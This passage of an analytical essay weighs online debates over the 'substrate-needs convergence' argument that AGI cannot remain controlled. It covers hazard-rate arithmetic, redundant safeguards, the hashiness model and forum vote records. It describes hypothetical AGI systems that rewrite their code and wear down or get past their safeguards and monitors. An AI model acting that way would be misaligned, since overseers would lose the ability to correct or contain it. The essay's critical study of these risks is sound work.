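Ellen compared Leake's insistence on this to insisting that a number can be divided by zero, and said that Leake had the burden of proof. The first AI in Leake's design does avoid a loop, because it never has to observe the results of its action. But the second AI has to run the world for a very long time and would presumably have to notice when its parts wore out or its plans went wrong, which would bring back the loop.

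Ellen also accused Leake of attributing a "magical quality" to error correction. Posting as Remmelt, he added a text he had written nine months earlier about the practical limits of error correction. He argued that tracking the side effects of one piece of code takes many other pieces, which have side effects of their own. In his view, making the AI more capable would add interactions faster than it added the means to monitor them. He also argued that the AI can't pause all its code while it inspects itself, because some of that code does the inspecting.

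His most convincing point was that error correction requires a definite original for comparison. A storage device has one, so it can detect a changed bit, but an AI that learns something new does not. Even perfectly copied code may do harm in a new setting. Leake's error-correcting codes could therefore preserve the successor's design without ensuring that it was safe.

The argument about monitoring is less convincing because it assumes that a monitor must track every side effect. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, can reveal almost any accidental change to the file, however large it is. A cap on a machine's power supply limits how much it can do, and nobody has to predict what it will do. Such limits aren't complete protection, since a small action can set off a much larger process elsewhere. But both examples show that a monitor doesn't always have to be more complex than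 the thing it monitors.

Leake had also said that an aligned AI would shut down itself and all other AIs if nothing else could prevent the disaster. Ellen's stronger claim doesn't rule this out, because it covers only an AGI that persists. An AGI that recognised the danger early and could still switch everything off could avoid extinction, even if Landry and Ellen were right about AGI that persists. They would need a further argument to show that an AGI would always notice too late or be unable to stop its own components.

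Readers elsewhere on LessWrong disagreed about whether a singleton would face selection. One thought that selection requires a population of agents competing for resources, so a single AI would face no immediate pressure. Another had once thought the same, but now considered substrate-needs convergence at least a risk even for a singleton. Ellen's definition of AGI favours the second view, because the components of a single agent can still vary and multiply.

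Cancer shows how this can happen, since an animal's cells can multiply at the expense of its body. Animals have defences against cancer because those with better defences lived longer and left more offspring. A singleton would have no rivals, so competition between singletons could not produce such defences. Its designers would have to build them in, and Leake gave no reason to be sure they could.

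### What a small yearly risk adds up to

Showing that control is always imperfect isn't enough to establish Ellen's stronger claim, that extinction tends to certainty as long as AGI persists. Let h₁ be the chance of a fatal failure in the first year, h₂ the chance in the second year if the first passed safely, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is then

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

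If every yearly chance is below 100%, this product tends to zero only when the yearly chances add up to infinity. If those chances fall fast enough to have a finite sum, there is still some chance of surviving forever. The following rates are invented for illustration.

| Yearly chance of fatal failure | Chance of failure within 500 years | Chance of failure over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | About 39% | Tends to certainty |
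| 0.0001% every year | About 0.05% | Tends to certainty |
| 1% in the first year, then halving every year | Under 2% | Under 2% |

In all three cases control is imperfect every year, but only the constant rates lead to certainty. To establish the stronger claim, Landry and Ellen would have to show that the yearly risk can't keep falling fast enough to avoid that certainty. They appeal to selection, arguing that uncontrolled effects would accumulate as the machinery grew. But the fundamental inequality doesn't give a yearly rate or show how it would change, so it doesn't establish which case applies. Porter and Leake didn't establish that the risk would keep falling either. Porter only called very long stability conceivable, and Leake assumed that an aligned AI could design it.

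The second row also shows why it might matter little that extinction is certain over infinite time. A constant yearly risk of one in a million would eventually lead to extinction, but 500 years would probably pass without it. One LessWrong commenter similarly wrote that substrate-needs convergence might be inevitable eventually, but that people might accept it if it took long enough. Landry's estimate of less than 500 years would answer this objection if he had supported it with a calculation.

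Porter proposed achieving very long stability through massive redundancy, meaning many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. If five safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in ten billion. But if there is also a 0.1% yearly chance that a single event disables all five, the total yearly risk is at least 0.1%, and over 500 years the risk again reaches about 39%. Adding a sixth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce that risk.

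Ellen's reply to Porter gives a reason to expect such shared weaknesses. He said redundancy works for systems such as aircraft software, where conditions are stable and engineers know what to protect. An AGI, he argued, would keep changing its code and hardware in ways its original safeguards were not built for, so one change could defeat several of them. Selection would make this worse by favouring variants that got past all of them. Porter would therefore need safeguards that work in very different ways and that someone keeps updating as the AGI changes. Ellen showed that copying the same safeguard many times would not be enough, but not that every set of safeguards must share a fatal weakness.

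## Restatements, testability and votes, 2023 to 2026

In a comment under *The Control Problem*, Ellen said he had tried more than ten times to summarise Landry's arguments. Roman Yen (2023), in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, summarised Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets* for readers without a technical background. Yen writes that carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500 °C and silicon compounds between 500 and 3,000 °C, so living things and machines need separate environments. In Yen's summary, only the machines could maintain a barrier between the two, and it would have to stay perfect forever, because a single pinhole could let through machinery that multiplies without limit.

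Yen then argues that the machines would have no reason to keep up the wall. In Yen's account, human trade rests on labour, intelligence and reproduction, and people could offer self-sufficient machines nothing of value in any of these.

A reader named Linda replied that this was "just a re-phrasing of the classical alignment problem". An AI won't care about people unless someone programs it to, but Yen had not shown that this was impossible. An AI that valued people for their own sake wouldn't need payment. Yen answers that an AGI keeps rewriting its code and would eventually overwrite any program for maintaining the wall. But Yen defines AGI as having "self-agency", meaning that nothing limits the decisions it makes, and Linda saw no strong reason to build an AI like that. Her objection succeeds because the definition already excludes any AGI that its builders have managed to limit.

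According to the reply to Linda, two agents with a common metabolism will grow more aligned over time, and two with different metabolisms will grow less aligned. The first claim is doubtful, because lions and gazelles have very similar metabolisms but are not aligned. The second is the claim Linda had asked Yen to support.

### Petillo starts from an aligned AI

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, posted in March 2024, Petillo dropped the wall and the trade. He supposed that engineers had built a superintelligence that shared human goals, and asked whether it would keep sharing them. He explained in the comments that an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone for reasons unrelated to substrate-needs convergence. Starting with an aligned one isolates what is new in the theory.

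Petillo also divided the argument into nine numbered steps so that readers could say which one they rejected. He aimed only to show that the argument was plausible and declined to say whether he thought it was true, though he had become less sceptical as he understood it better. This made the post easier to discuss, but he left the hardest part, the proof of step five, outside its scope. Step five is the claim that an AGI needs more control to preserve its values than any system can have, and several commenters called it the main crux.

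He offered an intuition for it. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas because the motions of its molecules average out, but they can't predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another, because tiny errors grow exponentially. Petillo asked which of these the world resembles more.

However, chaotic systems can sometimes be controlled. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit shaped by the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, and its operators keep it there with small thruster burns every few weeks. If each correction reduces the error to ε, and the error then grows at a rate λ for a time τ until the next correction, it never exceeds ε × e^(λτ), however long the mission lasts. But the operators know which few quantities to measure, and Ellen argues that an AGI would not.

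One commenter said the theory required an "incompetent superintelligence", one that spent too little effort finding and correcting harmful effects. Petillo answered that the task was supposed to be impossible, so more effort wouldn't help. This reply restates step five without supporting it.

Another commenter argued that small errors don't have to compound, because people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. Petillo replied that an AGI would be managing the whole world and wouldn't depend on living things. People ruining their environment have a reason to stop, because they will die too. This is a real difference, but the AGI in Petillo's scenario starts out sharing human goals, which gives it a different reason to stop.

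A defender of the theory cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight after two earlier crashes had prompted more safety controls. The defender argued that controls fail wherever nobody thought to look, and that with AGI the number of unknown factors would never shrink. The Boeing case is good evidence that control is never complete, but poor evidence that errors keep accumulating, because the aircraft landed safely and regulators grounded similar ones for inspection.

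Another commenter imagined a villager who is bitten by a werewolf and learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon. The commenter argued that the villager would presumably kill himself first, and that an aligned AI that foresaw its own corruption would likewise shut itself down, as Leake had argued. The defender called this circular and asked why the AI would be aligned at all, or why it wouldn't care more about its own future. But Petillo had granted alignment for the sake of argument, so the commenter was entitled to assume it.

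Petillo also asked whether the theory would apply to creatures bioengineered to do the work of an advanced AI. He was told that it would not, or only to a limited extent. Yet nobody could fully predict the effects of such creatures either. Here, as in Christiano's comparison to a child, the theory depends on the conflict between artificial and organic needs.

When a reader asked for a link to the proof of step five, Ellen warned that his answer would "sound unsatisfying". He asked whether the reader would recognise a proof if a mathematician filled a whiteboard with unfamiliar squiggles. In his experience, people usually failed to follow the argument if they spent less than a fifth as much time on it as he spent explaining it to them. He linked to a summary instead of a proof. Even if most readers could not have checked a proof, they could have asked someone who could.

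Petillo took a more practical approach in his later sequence, *Substrate Needs Convergence*. He asks readers to start with the nine-step summary, note their objections, read some posts meant to build intuition, and then return to the summary. He wants to hear any objections that remain. This still takes patience, but readers can form objections from the start.

### "Obvious crankery"

The argument also affected how people judged Ellen's other work. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors (2024) told both forums that they could not run the camp again without new funding. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, suspected that funders had good reasons for declining. Among other doubts about the camp, he asked why Ellen kept sharing writing by Landry "which I'm 90% sure is obvious crankery", citing Christiano's criticism and a post with −46 karma. Kwa said he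 didn't mean to attack Ellen's character, but worried that Ellen could not tell crankery from good research.

Ellen asked Kwa whether his reply to Christiano had been reasonable. "I have no idea because I don't understand it," Kwa answered. He wasn't going to read Landry to find out, because the work was hard to read and he already thought it was probably crankery. Ellen objected that such quick judgements could turn the community into an echo chamber. He asked whether, even if Kwa were 95% sure that the reasoning was unsound, the other 5% would be worth investigating, given how much a proof that alignment can't work would change.

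An argument can be serious and still be wrong, so Kwa's remaining 10% was not his probability that Landry was right. Ellen's point is better as advice to a community than to one busy researcher. A field with hundreds of members can spare a few people to study an unlikely argument that would change everyone's plans if it were true.

Ellen told Kwa that Anders Sandberg, a researcher long based in Oxford, had spent six hours discussing the argument in depth, and that Landry had received $170,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Ellen offered these as "social proof", just after warning that such indicators can be gamed.

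Impatience can't explain all of the scepticism. Lucius Bushnaq is a harder case for Ellen than Kwa, because he did engage with the argument. He had attended the camp two years earlier and debated the argument with Ellen and Landry in a shared document. He thought the camp was "fantastic" despite what he called Ellen's "cranky technical stuff", and he donated €5,000 to it. In a later exchange he told Ellen that Landry's arguments had not convinced him at all, and that he had given up because he couldn't get his reasons across. Ellen replied that being unconvinced is not a counterargument. That is true, but Ellen also recalled the counterargument Bushnaq had made at the camp, that a superintelligence could control any effect that selection might favour. Linsefors, who ran the camp with Ellen, also still thought alignment was probably possible.

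Ellen accepted some of the blame, saying he should not have shared some of Landry's writing because it was "not polished enough" and did not guide readers through the reasoning.

### More than 99 per cent

In October 2024 the protest group Stop AI announced that it would blockade OpenAI's office. Remmelt Ellen (2024), one of the group's organisers, published its press release with his own comments in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. The release put the probability of AGI causing human extinction above 99%. An EA Forum user called titotal replied that the text was "badly written, and it will hurt your cause". titotal wrote that readers would notice only the 99% and then find that few experts believed it, even among those who worry about AI. Ellen broadly agreed.

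He still defended the number. Failures would "build up toward lethality at some unknown rate", he wrote, so over a long enough period the risk would pass 99%. Reaching 99% takes about 460 years at a constant yearly risk of 1%, but about 460,000 years at 0.001%. When Vasco Grilo, another reader, put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years below one in a million, Ellen agreed as far as AI was concerned. The press release gave the opposite impression because it also warned that AGI could arrive that year, a warning Ellen rejected in his comments.

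On LessWrong, a critic accused Ellen of saying that mathematics had ruled out safe AI. Ellen denied ever claiming to have a mathematical proof. He said that Landry had reasoned in a formal notation that wasn't mathematics, and that he and Landry had since switched from "proof" to "formal reasoning" to avoid confusion. The distinction is fair, but Landry largely caused the confusion by writing of "our proof" and comparing it to Galois theory.

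The critic complained that understanding Landry to Landry's satisfaction would require mastering his 517-page book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*, which uses words like "theorem" and "axiom" in unusual senses. The critic had scanned a 134-page version without making sense of it. He had also read about 50 pages of Landry's articles and found them reasonably coherent, but thought Landry was far too confident. Ellen conceded that it would be a big red flag if Landry insisted that alignment researchers learn his framework, and thought other people should translate the reasoning into familiar terms.

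Ellen also asked why Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank. Sandberg's interest is a good reason to take Landry more seriously, but it doesn't show whether AGI can be controlled. The critic expected any paper with Sandberg to be respectable, but thought it would prove something like Rice's theorem, from premises too strong for the result to have much bearing on real AI.

The critic pointed out that failures in a semiconductor factory don't accumulate until everyone there is dead, because people and automated systems notice and correct errors. Ellen answered that factories also depend on a human economy. If they harmed too many people, nobody would be left to staff and supply them. An AGI that ran its own factories would lose this constraint and have only its control system to keep humans safe. This is one of Ellen's best replies, because it identifies a safeguard that the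 present-day evidence depends on. He would still have to show that the control system wouldn't be enough by itself.

### Testing the conclusion and testing the premises

The critic also objected to the method, writing that people who practise pseudoscience often produce something inscrutable and then "claim that no one can disprove it". Ellen does hold that the most direct test is unavailable. In the Stop AI post he wrote that no experiment can show in advance that AGI would be safe, because there is no AGI yet. He had argued in June 2023 that if people built one to test it and the trial failed, there might be nobody left to repeat it.

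A claim that is untestable in this way can still be open to evidence. Nobody can test by experiment whether a nuclear war would cause a worldwide famine, but scientists can measure how soot blocks sunlight and how crops respond to cold. Likewise, researchers could test Landry and Ellen's premises separately. They could let programs copy and modify themselves inside a sealed simulation, give an inspector a limited view of them, and measure how often harmful variants spread. Ellen could object that the real world is far more complex, but an experiment could still check, at small scales, his prediction that a system controls a smaller share of its own effects as it gains components.

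A thousand safe years with AGI would refute Landry's estimate of less than 500 years, but not the claim that extinction tends to certainty over infinite time. The estimate is therefore easier to test, at least in principle.

### The hashiness model

A LessWrong reader had once asked Ellen for a short, fully specified argument with a simple setup. Ellen replied that a simple model leaves things out and a complete one overwhelms people. The reader came to accept this but said that even an incomplete toy model would be a big step forward.

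Landry and Sandberg developed the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) invited applicants to turn the model into mathematics at AI Safety Camp. Ellen acknowledged that nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation showing that AGI can't be contained. Landry had formalised his reasoning with computer programs and "precise analytical language", which other researchers could not readily check.

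The name comes from hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one bit alters about half the bits of the output. In general, the only way to learn what a good hash function will produce is to run it. In Sandberg's sketch, simple functions on strings of bits stand in for the AGI and for the system meant to keep it aligned. Researchers can vary how complex the functions are and how much they mix information, to see when the alignment system can still ensure the desired output. If an AGI's effects on the world were very hash-like, a simpler controller would have no shortcut for telling safe actions from lethal ones.

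This question is clearer than any in the earlier exchanges, and the answer could go against Landry. A controller only has to find enough safe actions, not predict every action. If one action in a thousand were safe and the controller could test each reliably before taking it, it would need about a thousand tests on average to find a safe one. Landry would therefore have to show that reliable testing is also infeasible, and that the real world is hash-like in the ways that matter for human survival.

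Ellen promised at least one draft paper by April 2025. He asked applicants not to look for flaws until they understood the model, and admitted he couldn't give them good evidence beforehand that it was worth their time. The first paper would deal only with uncontainability, the weaker of his two claims, and leave the convergence on extinction for later work.

Landry supervised the team, Ellen managed the project and Sandberg led the research. The other members were Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu. The project summary in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* describes the work as "a first, exploratory step" towards understanding which parameters matter for controlling an agent. That is a reasonable result for a small team, but it falls far short of the theorem described in the plan.

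### What the votes record

Ellen's posts about the argument mostly scored low on the EA Forum, where he writes as Remmelt. He published fifteen posts there in the twelve days from 27 December 2022, many of them in a series on biases in judging AI risk. He later said he had hoped to make Landry better known before publishing more rigorous explanations. In September 2026, his list of posts showed scores for the fifteen ranging from −19, for "Challenge to the notion that anything is (maybe) possible with AGI", to +8. Four restatements from July to October 2025 scored +6 or +7.

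His posts on other subjects often scored much higher. The January 2024 appeal for AI Safety Camp reached +87, and a 2025 post criticising leading researchers at the AI company Anthropic reached +79.

Some posts have scores from both sites. The LessWrong figures below come from an April 2025 list of posts by Remmelt, except the one for *The Control Problem*, which is the number of upvotes Ellen reported in January 2024.

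| Post | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| *The Control Problem* (June 2023) | +4 | 47 |
| *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (October 2024) | −13 | −16 |
| *Formalize the Hashiness Model* (November 2024) | +2 | +3 |
| *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* (January 2025) | +10 | +3 |
| Funding appeal for AI Safety Camp 11 (December 2024) | +42 | +60 |
| "We're not prepared for an AI market crash" (April 2025) | +28 | +43 |

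Petillo's nine-step summary had 11 points on LessWrong in 2024. *The Control Problem* scored far higher on LessWrong than on the EA Forum with the same argument, so its low EA Forum score is weak evidence about its quality.

A net score also doesn't show how many people voted. Because strong votes count for so much, three people could have produced the −19. A score of +4 could come from very few voters, or from many whose votes nearly cancelled out.

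The votes also don't show why people cast them. Nick Laing strongly upvoted the Stop AI post while agreeing with all of titotal's criticisms, because he thought the protest mattered more than the text. Grilo strongly upvoted it because Ellen was acting on his beliefs. titotal's comment reached +121, but it was mostly about how the press release would look to the public.

Ellen thought he faced three obstacles at once: readers didn't know the author, the reasoning was counterintuitive and the conclusion was unwelcome. The scores partly fit this explanation. His criticism of Anthropic's researchers was also unwelcome to some readers, but it didn't require them to learn a new theory. He didn't mention that some readers might have understood the theory and found it unconvincing, as Bushnaq had. A downvote doesn't show whether a reader gave up early or studied the argument and found a mistake.
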